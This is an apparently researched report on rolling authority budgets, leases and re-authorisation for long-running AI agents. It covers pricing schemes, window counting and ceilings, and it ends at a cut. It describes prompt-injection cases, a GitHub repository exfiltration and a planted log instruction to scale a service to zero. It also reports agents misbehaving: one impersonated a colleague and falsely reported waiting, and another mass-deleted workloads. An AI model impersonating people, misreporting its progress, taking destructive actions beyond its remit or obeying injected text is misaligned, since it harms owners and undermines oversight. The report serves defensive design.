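# Rolling authority budgets and mandatory re-authorisation for long-running AI agents

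## What a rolling authority budget is and which problem it addresses

A rolling authority budget limits how much an AI agent may do with each kind of tool over a recent period, for instance no more than five deletions in the last 24 hours. Under mandatory re-authorisation, the agent's permission lapses at a set time unless a responsible person, or a checker with that person's authority, renews it. Together they suit agents that work for days or weeks while nobody watches each step. Computer security has used both on people and ordinary programs for years. Their use on AI agents is recent, and most of the complete designs are proposals from 2026 without field trials.

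### Agents, tool calls and grants

In this report, an agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. The model only produces text, so a developer gives it descriptions of tools it can use, such as programs that read a file, send an email or shut down a server. To use one, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and fills in the details. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model works from. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that security decisions should be made at each tool call, because that is when a plan affects the outside world.

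A grant is a recorded decision that lets the agent perform certain operations on certain resources, such as writing to one code repository. The agent uses the grant through a credential, usually a token that the service accepts as proof of permission. The agent's owner is the person or organisation it acts for. The enforcement point is software between the agent and the service that checks each tool call or issues each credential, and refuses what the grant does not cover. It sits outside the model so that a counter in it keeps counting regardless of what the model reads. An instruction to "send at most ten emails" is only more text to the model, and text on a hostile web page can contradict it.

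Most agents in business use still take only a few steps on their own. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use and found that 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Practitioners answered that question for only 60 of the systems, the sample probably leans towards the researchers' own contacts, and the answers date from July to October 2025. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the numbers as fixed prevalence. Their interviews also found agents working within tight limits. In 16 of 20 teams, the agent followed a workflow laid out in advance, and the one team that let its agent explore freely did so in a sandbox.

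A rolling authority budget is meant for agents that run much longer than usual without a person seeing them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, a coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The typical agent of that period hardly needed a rolling budget, since a person saw it again within minutes.

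In a hypothetical example, a small software company runs a maintenance agent for two weeks. The agent updates old software libraries, repairs failing tests, tells colleagues and suppliers what it has changed, and removes unused cloud servers. Its tools, each of them ordinary, fall into four categories: reading, code changes, outgoing messages, and cloud operations that delete something or spend money. The company owns the agent, and the engineer in charge of infrastructure makes decisions on the company's behalf.

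### Approve everything, or approve once

The engineer has two usual ways of giving such an agent its permissions. The first is to approve every action, so the agent stops before each tool call and waits for her. This puts human judgement on every step, but she has to be available for two weeks, and the agent stands idle whenever she sleeps. A job of this length may well contain thousands of calls, most of them harmless reads, and people in this position tend to approve requests without checking them closely (users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of prompts). Because she judges requests one at a time, she also has no running total, and the fortieth deletion of the day looks much like the first.

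Or she can issue a standing grant, with no limit on use and no expiry date. The agent then never waits, but at any time its own mistakes, or text that someone else gets in front of the model, could lead it to do anything its credential allows. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) illustrates this with a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one repository, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. In a reported attack on this arrangement, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

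A narrower token would have blocked that attack, but it would also have stopped the agent from doing the user's next job, fixing a failing build, which requires writing code. Owners who do not want to issue a new token every hour grant a broad one instead, and most of its permissions go unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which identities on cloud platforms used 1% of their permissions.

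### How a sound permission goes stale

A standing permission that was right at an agent's first step can be wrong by the fiftieth, even if it is narrow and nobody has changed it. This is authorisation decay, and it can happen when the task, the instructions or the data change.

On the first day, the engineer lets the maintenance agent delete idle test servers. By the ninth day, the sales team has put a customer demonstration on one of them, but the server is still labelled "test" and idle most of the time. A failing test has led the agent to the payment code. Its permission to edit the repository covers that code, but the engineer had library updates in mind when she granted it. She has also asked the agent to pause messages to one supplier, but her note is no longer in its context. The agent has also read a support ticket from a stranger, which may contain instructions of its own. Parkinson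 and colleagues' design addresses this last risk. Because material stays in the agent's context after its permission to read that material ends, the design keeps the whole session marked until someone discards the context.

It is hard to say how fast permissions decay, and the nearest evidence concerns errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record already contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because every run in the sample failed, the study can't be used to estimate how often agents go wrong. A language model did the annotation, and many of the runs were short compared with a two-week job. Still, the finding is evidence against relying on the agent to notice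 that circumstances have changed and come back to ask, which a review on a fixed date does not require.

### One limit on quantity, one on time

The control combines two separate limits, a budget and a lease. For each tool category, the budget limits how much the agent may do within a rolling window, such as the most recent 24 hours, and the agent regains room for new actions as old ones pass out of the window. Some designs count the minutes a permission is held instead of the actions taken. The lease limits how long the agent keeps a permission, which expires automatically at a set time or after a set number of uses. The agent can continue only after re-authorisation, a new decision to renew, narrow, widen or end the grant, so the permission stays expired if nobody responds.

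*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) separates quantity and time in much the same way. Its contract between an owner and an agent lists resources, such as tokens, calls and dollars, and sets a separate duration. The contract becomes "violated" if the agent uses up any resource and "expired" if it runs out of time. But the budget covers the whole contract and only runs down, and the scheme has no renewal step. An agent that works for weeks needs a budget that refills and a permission that somebody can extend.

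Suppose the engineer allows the maintenance agent five cloud operations in any 24 hours and gives it a three-day lease. Whatever goes wrong, the agent can then delete or buy at most fifteen things before the next review. That maximum is the agent's exposure. If she keeps the budget but drops the lease, the agent can carry out 70 operations over the two weeks without anyone re-authorising it. If she keeps only the lease, it can carry out as many as the cloud provider will process in three days.

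Surapani and colleagues found the lack of this kind of cumulative limit to be one of the two main gaps in current agent authorisation. An enforcement point that checks only whether the agent may send each message can correctly approve five hundred messages in a row that nobody wanted.

A count treats all operations alike, even though one of the five cloud operations might delete the production database. Most serious designs therefore add a ceiling, meaning operations or combinations of permissions that are forbidden however much budget remains. In a case described by Wang and colleagues, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only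 two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and the run was over in 22 minutes. Neither a daily quota of ordinary size nor a daily expiry would have caught the renaming, which the agent should not have had the power to do.

### The $47,000 loop

In the best-known story in this field, four LangChain-style agents were researching market data when two of them began asking each other for clarification. This went on for eleven days and led to a $47,000 bill for the underlying model. Ye and Tan open their paper with this story. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses it as a running example, comparing the bill with the $50 that a bounded run should have stayed under.

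Both present the story as fact, but ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) traces it to GetOnStack, a company that was developing a product to guard against this kind of failure, and warns readers about the promotional purpose. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces the first version to Medium, with a retelling by the outlet Tech Startups in November 2025. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names the engineer who published it, Teja Kusireddy. The weekly costs in the story are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658, not $47,000. It is safest to treat the loop as a reported incident with a plausible mechanism and uncertain dollar amounts.

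The story is still a useful illustration. Spread evenly, $47,000 over eleven days is about $178 an hour, so a limit of $50 in any 24 hours would have halted the agents after about 17 minutes, or later if spending started slowly. Anhaia claims that a $50 cap per conversation would have ended the loop in the first week, but the team found the loop in week four after it had run for eleven days, so it cannot have begun before week two. At the same average rate, a one-day lease would have allowed roughly $4,300 of spending and a one-week lease nearly $30,000. A lease helps only if the person who renews it reads the agents' messages to each other. According to Anhaia, the dashboard was green for all eleven days, so anyone relying on it would have renewed the lease.

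Two other cases pull the limits further apart. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build a Production-Safe Agent Loop* reports a Claude Code loop of July 2025 that burned between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours, again without verification. A daily expiry would have come many hours too late for that one, whereas a $50 limit would have tripped in about a minute. At the other extreme, the researchers behind *Agents of Chaos* (2026) set two agents talking, and the conversation lasted at least nine days on about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill. At the prices Anhaia quotes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that is less than a dollar. No sensible spending limit would ever notice it, but a lease of a day or a week would have ended it. (The researchers later found that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages, so it was not really a loop.)

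All three cases concern the cost of running the model, which is easy to meter. But an authority budget has to count actions, which vary far more in the harm they do than in what they cost to run.

### Budgets for people came first

Parkinson and colleagues trace the idea to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the United States government. JASON proposed that intelligence agencies measure the risk of access in tokens. One token represented the risk of giving an average employee with Secret clearance an electronic copy of one document for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens, and JASON suggested issuing new ones every year. Proposals in 2007 and 2008 added a market in which employees could buy tokens. Budget-based access control followed in 2010 and gave people a periodic allowance for exceptional access. A version from 2012 and 2013 tied budgets to job roles.

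That last version's designers worried that users would find the accounting a burden and would spend whatever was left before each round closed to avoid losing it. A rolling window removes the closing date. But the older schemes also relied on self-interest, since an employee who used up a budget quickly could expect an audit. An agent does not fear an audit, so the enforcement point alone has to restrain its spending.

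"Rolling authority budget" is a descriptive name for a combination of a quantity limit for each tool category, a moving window, a lease and a renewal. It is not an established standard, and designers combine the parts differently. Parkinson and colleagues combine a replenishing budget with leases and a ceiling. They describe both how best to build this and how well it would work as open research questions.

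## Sorting tools into categories and pricing their actions

The simplest authority budget, a single daily total for every kind of tool call, fails because most of an agent's calls only read data. In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) replayed 30 recorded runs of a retail customer-service agent and found that only 43 of its 212 tool calls took actions that the paper's pricing scheme charges for. In 30 airline runs, the figure was 48 of 181. Most of the other calls were lookups.

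A single limit on total calls counts a deletion the same as opening a log. If the maintenance agent makes 1,000 calls on an ordinary day, five of which delete or buy something, a limit of 1,000 lets it do its work but also lets it delete 1,000 things on a bad day. A limit of five makes deletion fairly safe but prevents the agent from reading a sixth file. With a limit between the two, a morning of heavy reading can use up the allowance before the agent gets to a repair that somebody needs.

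Giving each tool category its own budget prevents read actions from using up the budget for other actions. Within a category, more harmful actions have higher prices.

### Where to draw the lines

Tools can be sorted by the kind of operation they perform. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) does this for agents that look after Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. "Observe" tools only read. "Propose" tools prepare a change for a person to accept, such as a pull request, a set of code edits that a colleague reviews before merging. "Act" tools change the running system directly, and the strictest tier covers deletion. The agent's freedom in each tier depends on whether it works in development, staging (a rehearsal copy of the live system) or production.

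| Tool tier | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | automatic | automatic | automatic |
| Propose (pull request, dry run) | automatic | automatic | automatic, but a person merges |
| Act (change) | automatic | automatic, with notification | needs approval |
| Destroy (delete) | needs approval | needs approval | denied |

Podala Narasimha recommends a "propose" version of every "act" tool, so that most repairs are reviewed before they reach production. The paper also recommends limiting the number of changes per time window, but it gives no specific limits and reports no measurements.

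The same tool can belong in different tiers depending on how it is called. In Kubernetes, for example, the "scale" operation sets how many copies of a program run. Going from three copies to five is routine, but going to zero shuts the program down. The basic permission system in Kubernetes can only allow or forbid scaling, so the enforcement point has to check the requested number of copies each time.

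Another approach sorts operations by whether the agent could undo them. Malhotra (2026), who works at Anthropic on the systems that test and merge code, proposes an "undo test" in the conference talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*. If the agent can restore the previous state by itself and the damage from a mistake would be tolerable, it goes ahead and the system logs what it did. Otherwise somebody else must approve. In one of his examples, an agent may switch a new feature on for staff and switch it off again when they report bugs, but it cannot switch the feature on for customers.

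Malhotra also separates failures people notice from failures they don't. If an agent wrongly re-enables a skipped test, the build turns red and an engineer can skip the test again. If it wrongly skips a test, every check stays green and a bug may reach customers. In his team's service, the agent may therefore re-enable tests, but only the engineer on call may skip them.

An action's reversibility and visibility can suggest different categories. Skipping a test takes seconds to reverse, but nobody knows it was skipped. People notice within minutes when a busy server is deleted, but the deletion may be permanent. An owner who used only one criterion would put one of these actions in the wrong category, so it is safer to apply both and use the stricter result. Visibility matters more for an agent that runs for weeks, because a reviewer is likely to renew its permission without ever learning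 of a mistake that is hard to notice.

Chen offers the most precise scheme, with seven classes. The classifier uses the tool's specification to determine what an action does and ignores the agent's description of it. It checks first whether the action binds an outside party, then whether it moves money, and then how it changes stored data. A payment that also commits a supplier therefore counts as an external commitment.

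| Class | What the action does | If the budget cannot cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | changes nothing | free, with a separate read budget |
| Additive write | only adds data | free |
| Modifying write | overwrites something recoverable | the system records the change without making it |
| Destructive | overwrites or removes something for good | the system logs the proposal |
| Low payment | moves money up to a fixed cap | free |
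| High payment | moves money above the cap | the system drafts it for approval |
| External commitment | binds a party outside the system | the request goes to a person |

The cap on low payments stays fixed however large the budget is, so a larger budget does not let an agent's big refunds count as low payments. The rules are explicit but still leave room for judgement. For example, Chen puts booking a flight under high payments when listing examples and under external commitments when reporting results. Exempting some classes from the budget is also open to question, since adding a name to a list of administrators counts as an additive write and so uses none of the budget.

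### Count, score or toll

The simplest pricing rule is a plain count, in which every action in a category counts as one. If the agent has taken n actions in the current window and the limit is L, the enforcement point allows the next one only if n is less than L. The platform operator chooses L. Nobody has to estimate harm, and the agent gains nothing by describing an action differently.

An incident in Malhotra's talk is the best argument for this approach. A cleanup agent using Malhotra's own credentials was about to delete workloads (programs and jobs on a cluster) that it considered unused. One stage of its pipeline returned nothing, so the filter disappeared and the selection matched every workload. The agent deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds, affecting roughly 20 engineers. Some of the deleted workloads were long training jobs, possibly without saved checkpoints.

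An hourly review would have had a one in forty chance of falling within those 90 seconds, and the reviewer would then have had to react faster than the agent, which was deleting two workloads a second. A cap does not depend on anyone reacting in time. After the incident, a neighbouring team limited hourly deletions for each kind of resource in each namespace, a named partition of the cluster. People can bypass the cap in exceptional cases, but not from inside an agent's session. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the loop after "a few tens of workloads", though he gives no measured results for the new cap. How well a cap works depends heavily on how the team draws the categories, and caps on individual namespaces also need a cap on total deletions. If the 20 engineers had worked in 20 namespaces with ten workloads each, a cap of ten per namespace would have allowed all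 200 deletions.

A count works well when a category is narrow. In a broad one, a score can tell a trivial action from a grave one. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each action a receives a score ι(a) between 0, for something fully reversible such as a database query, and 1, for something that nobody can take back. The scores add up:

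I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

When I(t) reaches the budget, the agent must pause until a person re-authorises it. This is meant to catch a run of minor, individually authorised actions that together do something irreversible. In Sahoo's scheme, developers build the classification into the agent, procurement agencies verify it, national regulators set minimum standards for it, and the commander chooses the budget for each mission. Only the commander can replenish the budget, so this budget does not refill with time.

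The only illustration is an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5.0, with a joint limit of 25.0 for the formation. Sahoo says that the framework's metrics still need empirical calibration. Sahoo gives transmitting a weapons release authorisation as an example of an action that scores 1, so by the sum alone, a drone with a budget of 5.0 could transmit five of them before it had to pause. The framework contains other checks, but because the scale stops at 1, no single action can exceed a drone's full budget unless that budget is below 1.

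Chen's scheme has no upper limit on price. It borrows from insurance, where a company sets money aside against each risk it accepts. Before an action runs, software estimates how much more the owner might lose from it than from a safe substitute, such as logging the proposal, and adds a margin for error:

toll = estimated extra loss + safety margin

An action runs only if its toll fits within what remains of a fixed reserve. Running it permanently deducts the full toll, even if nothing goes wrong. Whoever writes the agent's contract sets the reserve and the cap on small payments, while the tolls come from the software's simulations.

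Chen proves that total losses stay within total tolls throughout the job with a probability of at least 95%, provided that the chances of each toll falling short of its action's loss add up to no more than 5%. This condition is hard to meet in a long job. Spread evenly over 1,000 priced actions, the 5% allows each toll a one in 20,000 chance of being too low, and few owners will have enough accident records to estimate a probability that small. Chen had not yet tested the condition on held-out data.

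Chen's tests covered database work, a refund simulator, and the retail and airline recordings. In the simulator, which has only five scenarios, an unrestricted agent lost $302 on average. With a fixed cap on each action, the agent received 75% of the authority it requested, weighted by severity, but still lost $287. With a reserve of 700 units, it received 77% and lost $147. This is the nearest thing to evidence that a priced, cumulative limit beats a simple rule, but the simple rule Chen tested was a cap on the size of each action, not an hourly count like the one Malhotra describes.

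The reserve needed to release half the authority ranged from 289 units for refunds to 6,457 for the database (another passage puts the database figure beyond the range tested). An owner therefore cannot reuse a reserve figure from a different job.

Prices also invite splitting. A $500 refund had a toll of 675 units, too much for a reserve of 500, but ten $50 coupons passed as low payments and cost nothing. Chen closed the gap by charging on the running total for each customer within a rolling window. Above $50, every further dollar costs 1.5 units:

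toll on the total = 1.5 × (total − 50)

Ten coupons then use 675 units, the same as the refund. The system also calculates the batch's total before releasing any coupons, since otherwise the first few would still go through.

### What no budget should buy

A price blocks an action only while the agent's budget is too small to cover it. In Chen's live test, one task involved a database table that looked unused but was still in use. The toll for deleting it was about 6,359 units. With a reserve of 500 units, three language models caused no loss, which was nearly guaranteed because the reserve could not cover the toll. With 6,500 units, two of the models deleted the table in all five runs and the third did so in two. An owner who enlarges a reserve so that ordinary work can continue may not notice which deletions it now covers.

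A limit on the number of actions has the same weakness, since it always allows at least one. Podala Narasimha imagines an attacker who plants a line in a log telling any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling the shop's checkout service to zero. Obeying takes only one change, which is within any daily limit. The framework's sample policy therefore forbids agents outright from scaling a workload to zero, deleting one, or altering the namespaces that hold the cluster's own controls and the agents themselves.

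These are ceilings, and the enforcement point has to check them before any price. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) builds this order into its definition of an allowed action. The action must first pass every fixed rule on identity, tools, data, budget and approval, and the system then compares its estimated risk with a limit. The paper's medium security profile requires a person to approve destructive actions, and its high profile also requires approval for writes and any action with effects outside the system.

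Tripathi and colleagues report that, on their own workload, their system intervened in 94.8% of actions that broke policy, while agents completed 86.9% of tasks. An intervention could be a request for approval or a redirection, so the system refused fewer than 94.8% of those actions.

Some ceilings have to cover combinations whose parts are each harmless alone. The best-known rule concerns three properties of an agent's session: it takes in untrusted input, it can reach sensitive data, and it has a channel to the outside. Podala Narasimha credits the idea to Willison, who popularised it, and to Meta, which calls its version the "Agents Rule of Two". The GitHub attack on the coding assistant needed all three, namely a stranger's instruction, private repositories, and a way to publish them. An agent could carry out such an attack by reading one public page, reading one private file and making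 one post. These actions fall into two categories, and each would have a low price. No sensible price on any of them would have prevented the attack, but removing one of the three properties would have.

An owner can remove one of the three properties by choosing which tools bring in outside text, where to store secrets, and which addresses the agent can contact. Podala Narasimha allows an agent to have all three if a person approves, so the ceiling limits the agent's budget but not the person's decision. The paper also defines the properties more broadly, counting privileged actions alongside sensitive data, and changes to a system's state alongside outside communication. Under these definitions, an agent that reads a stranger's ticket and can delete a server has all three properties, because deleting a server is both a privileged action and a change of state.

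### Tools that can do everything

This scheme assumes that the enforcement point can identify what each action does. But a shell or a Python interpreter runs whatever code the agent writes, and that code can read, edit, delete, send messages and spend money. If the shell gets its own category, the agent can use that category's budget for actions the other categories were supposed to limit.

Chen encountered this problem with a tool that passes raw commands to a database. In that test, destroying data had a toll of 1,000 units and the reserve held 500. When the agent sent a command to delete a table, the system classed it as an external commitment, applied a toll of 230 units and let it through. Chen then had the system parse the command before setting the toll, which raised the toll to 1,000 and blocked the deletion. The parser covers only the command patterns in the test.

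Parsing is much less dependable for a shell or an interpreter, because a program can assemble a command from fragments as it runs, or download and start a second program. Tripathi and colleagues divide the chance that an unsafe action gets through into the chance that the enforcement point has wrong facts about the action and the chance that it decides wrongly on correct facts. Their proofs address only the decision. They list incomplete classification of commands among the sources of wrong facts, and budgets cannot fix that problem, however they are arranged.

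When the system cannot interpret a request, Chen's cautious rule has it collect up to five plausible readings and charge for the most expensive one. This is reasonable for a garbled refund request, but the most expensive reading of an arbitrary script will often be a deletion, so the rule comes close to banning scripts.

Controlling what the tool can reach is more practical. Podala Narasimha runs generated code in a sandbox with no credentials and no route to the internet, so the code can't affect anything outside it. To change something outside, the agent must use a separate, named tool with its own category. The Kubernetes server that receives all changes then checks them a second time, and it recognises a deletion whether the request came from the approved tool or from a script with a stolen token. Categories based on effects and resources work even when the tool's name reveals nothing.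 If a shell must keep a live credential, the owner should price the shell by the worst operation that the credential allows.

### Prices for the maintenance agent

The engineer began with a flat limit of five cloud operations in any 24 hours. She can now improve on that limit, although the numbers below are hypothetical and there is no published test she could use to set them.

Her first problem is that the same agent reads support tickets and the release notes of outside libraries, sees private code, and writes to suppliers. She divides its work into two kinds of session. The code session reads outside text, edits the private repository and runs tests in a sandbox, which can download libraries only from the company's approved copies. It has no cloud tools and cannot send messages. The operations session manages servers and sends messages, but it reads only usage figures and merged pull requests.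 Text from a stranger can still reach this session inside a pull request, but a colleague will have reviewed it first.

| Category | Budget in any 24 hours | Price | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2,000 points | 1 per call | passwords, keys, customer records |
| Code changes | 20 points | 1 per pull request | merging its own work, skipping or deleting tests, payment code |
| Outgoing messages | 12 points | 1 to a colleague, 3 to a supplier | anyone not on her list |
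| Cloud operations | 5 points | 1 to stop a server and keep its disk, 5 to delete one, 1 per $20 spent | production systems, backups, its own permissions |

There is a ceiling on skipping tests because the agent's job is to repair failing ones, and skipping a test only hides the failure. A reviewer could overlook a skipped test in a long pull request, so the enforcement point also compares how many tests ran before and after the change. Purchases are charged by the dollar, so the agent gains no advantage by splitting them.

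Under the undo test, cloud operations that are harder to reverse use more of the agent's budget. On the ninth day, the agent may well choose to stop or delete the idle "test" server that now holds the sales team's demonstration. If it stops the server, the sales team will notice as soon as they need it, and the server can be restarted from its disk. Deleting it would use up the whole day's budget. Over a three-day lease, the agent can stop at most fifteen servers or permanently delete three.

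## Counting use over a moving window of time

A limit of 20 messages a day has to specify when a day begins and which past messages still count. Programmers have long faced this choice in rate limiting, which caps how many requests a client can send to an online service. They mostly use a fixed window, a sliding log or a token bucket. Of these, only the sliding log holds an agent to 20 messages in any 24-hour period, while the other two can allow 40.

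### Three ways to count to twenty

A fixed window divides time into blocks, here calendar days, and keeps one counter for the current block. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) describes a procedure in which the enforcement point checks which block the current time falls in and resets the counter to zero if a new block has begun since the last request. If the counter is below the limit of 20, the enforcement point adds one and lets the message through. If the counter has reached 20, it refuses the message.

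If a daily limit of 20 messages resets at midnight, an agent can send 20 at 23:55 and another 20 at 00:05, so 40 messages go out in ten minutes without exceeding either day's limit. *Rate Limiting Algorithms*, a set of programming notes, treats this doubling as acceptable for many uses but dangerous for payments. According to Apache APISIX's *API Gateway Rate Limiting*, fixed windows remain widespread because they are simple and use few computing resources. The reset can also come at an awkward local time, because code that divides the computer's clock by the length of a day usually starts each day at midnight Greenwich time, which is four or five in the afternoon in California.

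A sliding log counts the messages sent in the past 24 hours instead of dividing time into blocks. The enforcement point stores the time of every message it allows. When the agent asks to send another, the enforcement point deletes all entries more than 24 hours old and counts the rest. If fewer than 20 remain, it logs the new message and sends it. An agent that sends 20 messages at 23:55 on Monday has to wait until 23:55 on Tuesday to send the next.

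For priced actions, each entry also holds the action's price, and the enforcement point adds up prices instead of counting entries. The log takes more storage than a counter, which matters for a service with millions of clients. The extra storage hardly matters for the maintenance agent, because even its largest budget, 2,000 reads a day, needs at most 2,000 short entries.

A token bucket is an allowance that refills steadily. (These tokens are units of allowance, not credentials or fragments of text.) *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) describes it with two numbers, the size of the bucket and the rate at which tokens arrive. Tokens that arrive when the bucket is full are lost. At each request, the enforcement point updates the level:

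level = min(capacity, previous level + refill rate × time since the last update)

An agent can send a message if its bucket holds at least one token, and each message removes one. With a capacity of 20 and a refill of 20 a day, a new token arrives every 72 minutes. An agent with a full bucket can send 20 messages at once and then one every 72 minutes, for a total of 40 in 24 hours.

In any period, a bucket allows at most its capacity plus the refill during that period. An owner who wants no more than 20 messages in any 24 hours therefore has to choose a capacity and a daily refill that add up to 20, such as 5 and 15. The agent can then average only 15 messages a day in the long run.

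| | Fixed window | Sliding log | Token bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | a counter and the current day | the time of each recent message | a level and the time of the last update |
| Most messages in ten minutes | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Most in any 24 hours | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Wait after a full burst | until midnight | 24 hours | 72 minutes |
| Most in a three-day lease | 80 | 60 | 80 |

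The counting method also affects the maintenance agent's exposure. A limit of five cloud operations a day caps a three-day lease at 15 operations only with a sliding log. A lease from Monday noon to Thursday noon includes parts of four calendar days, so a fixed daily window would allow 20. A bucket that holds five and refills at five a day would also allow 20. A sliding log fails too if the enforcement point starts a new log with each lease, because the agent could use a full day's budget just before a renewal and another just after it.

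A limit described as "sliding" may still allow a burst of use when one window ends and the next begins. *Pricing4APIs* (2023), a model of the price plans that online services offer, contrasts fixed blocks with sliding windows in an example where the last second contains four requests but the current one-second block contains only two. It also describes a one-week sliding window that opens with the first request, on a Wednesday afternoon, and closes a week later. That window starts at a different time for each client, but the count still starts again after it closes. With a daily limit of 20 counted this way, an agent could send one message to open the window, 19 just before it closed and 20 just after, for a total of 39 within minutes.

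*AgentWall* (2026) reports a test of software that limits an agent to 30 tool calls in 60 seconds. The software allowed the first 30 of 35 consecutive commands and refused the last five. This confirms that the limit works, but a fixed window and a sliding log would both give that result. To tell them apart, a tester would have to send one burst just before a minute ends and another just after.

### Which events use up the budget

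An agent often tries again after a refusal, so it matters whether refused requests count. The code in *Rate Limiting Patterns* counts them, because it increments the counter before checking the limit. This is harmless in a fixed window, where the counter resets at midnight anyway, but in a sliding log it can lock the agent out. An agent that retries every hour keeps 24 entries in the log, so if the limit is 20, it can't send anything until it stops retrying.

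*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, applies its rate limit before checking whether the agent may use the tool. That order suits a limit on traffic, because every request uses server time. An authority budget limits the effects of an agent's actions, so the enforcement point should count only allowed actions against it.

The budget should also count each action before it runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated fifty purchasing agents that all respond to the same price alert, with a limit on the total loss their purchases could leave behind. A budget that reserved each purchase's likely worst loss in advance stayed within the limit in all 300 runs. With a circuit breaker, which halts the agents once losses reach the limit, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the breaker detected them instantly and 2.2 times when it detected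 them fifty time steps late in a thousand-step simulation.

### Short windows for bursts, long ones for campaigns

An exact limit of 20 messages a day still lets an agent send all 20 in one minute, and lets a patient attacker send 20 every day for weeks. Mohammadi recommends short windows to limit bursts and longer ones to limit campaigns, in which someone spreads the harm out to stay under each limit. When the simulation spread a campaign over three windows and reset the budget at the start of each one, 72% of the campaign got through.

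Adding a limit over a longer period does not necessarily help. Mohammadi tried one at 1.5 times the single-window budget and describes it as "an outage or a no-op". Ordinary purchases typically filled about 85% of a window's budget, so three windows of normal business would need roughly two and a half times that budget, which suggests how the longer limit could cause an outage.

A limit over a long window has to be higher than normal use but lower than the total the shorter limits would allow. For an agent that usually sends 60 messages a week, an owner might combine limits of five an hour, 20 a day and 80 a week. Ordinary work would rarely reach the weekly limit, but an agent that sent 20 messages every day would reach it after four days.

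### Charging for permission the agent holds

Unused permissions don't reduce a budget that counts actions, although a hostile instruction could exploit any of them. Elastic least privilege, the design by Parkinson and colleagues, instead deducts from the budget for every minute an agent holds extra authority, whether or not the agent uses it.

The agent starts with a baseline of permissions that don't count against its budget. Its owner also sets an envelope, the most it can obtain without a change of policy. Within that envelope, the agent can request one kind of operation on one resource, such as writing to a named repository. The issuer, the service that hands out credentials, grants or refuses the request automatically.

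Each permission has a weight w for its power. Reading weighs 1, writing 3, and administering, which means changing settings or other people's access, 9. The price per minute of everything the agent holds above its baseline is the cost rate:

ρ = s × Σ (h × w)

The sum covers all the extra permissions. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a ceiling, such as the ban on combining untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel. If φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has, then

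s = 1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier s is 1.5 when a session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The issuer refuses any permission that would add the third, however much of the budget is left. Because s multiplies the whole sum, a permission that brings the session closer to the ceiling also makes every permission the agent already holds use more of the budget.

The factor h makes repeated requests more expensive:

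h = 1 + λ × Σ 2^(−age/T)

The sum covers the agent's earlier requests, including refused ones, and "age" is the time since each request. A request from a moment ago adds almost λ, and one from T minutes ago adds half of that. The issuer fixes h for each permission when granting it.

The agent pays from a token bucket. While the budget b is neither empty nor full, it changes at the rate

db/dt = r − ρ

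where r is the refill per minute. Refill never takes the budget above its capacity, and when it reaches zero, the issuer withdraws every extra permission. Before granting a request, the issuer also checks that the current budget could pay for everything the agent would then hold for a set time, ten minutes in the paper's example. If it could not, the request goes to the owner. The owner can approve a top-up, which the agent can spend only on the approved permissions.

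Each extra permission has a lease of at most L/w. If L is 60 minutes, the agent can hold a read permission for an hour, a write permission for 20 minutes and an administrative permission for just under seven minutes. If the agent returns a permission early, that permission immediately stops using up the budget.

These rules put a limit on exposure, measured as weight multiplied by minutes held. Over any period:

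exposure ≤ opening budget + refill + approved top-ups

This applies the token bucket's rule, capacity plus refill, to permissions. With a full budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, a day's exposure without top-ups cannot exceed 600 + 7,200 = 7,800 units, or a little over five read permissions held all day. The limit holds however the model behaves, provided the agent can get credentials only through the issuer and the issuer can withdraw permissions promptly (any delay adds to the exposure). Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that s and h add nothing to this guarantee. These parameters affect what the agent can get for its budget.

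Time is a poor measure of damage, though. Malhotra's cleanup agent did its damage in 90 seconds. Even at the top weight of 9, holding a permission for that long uses only 13.5 units of a 600-unit budget, before the multipliers. Parkinson and colleagues recommend putting authority under the ceiling, or requiring approval for each use, if its misuse can't be undone.

### A build fix and an attack

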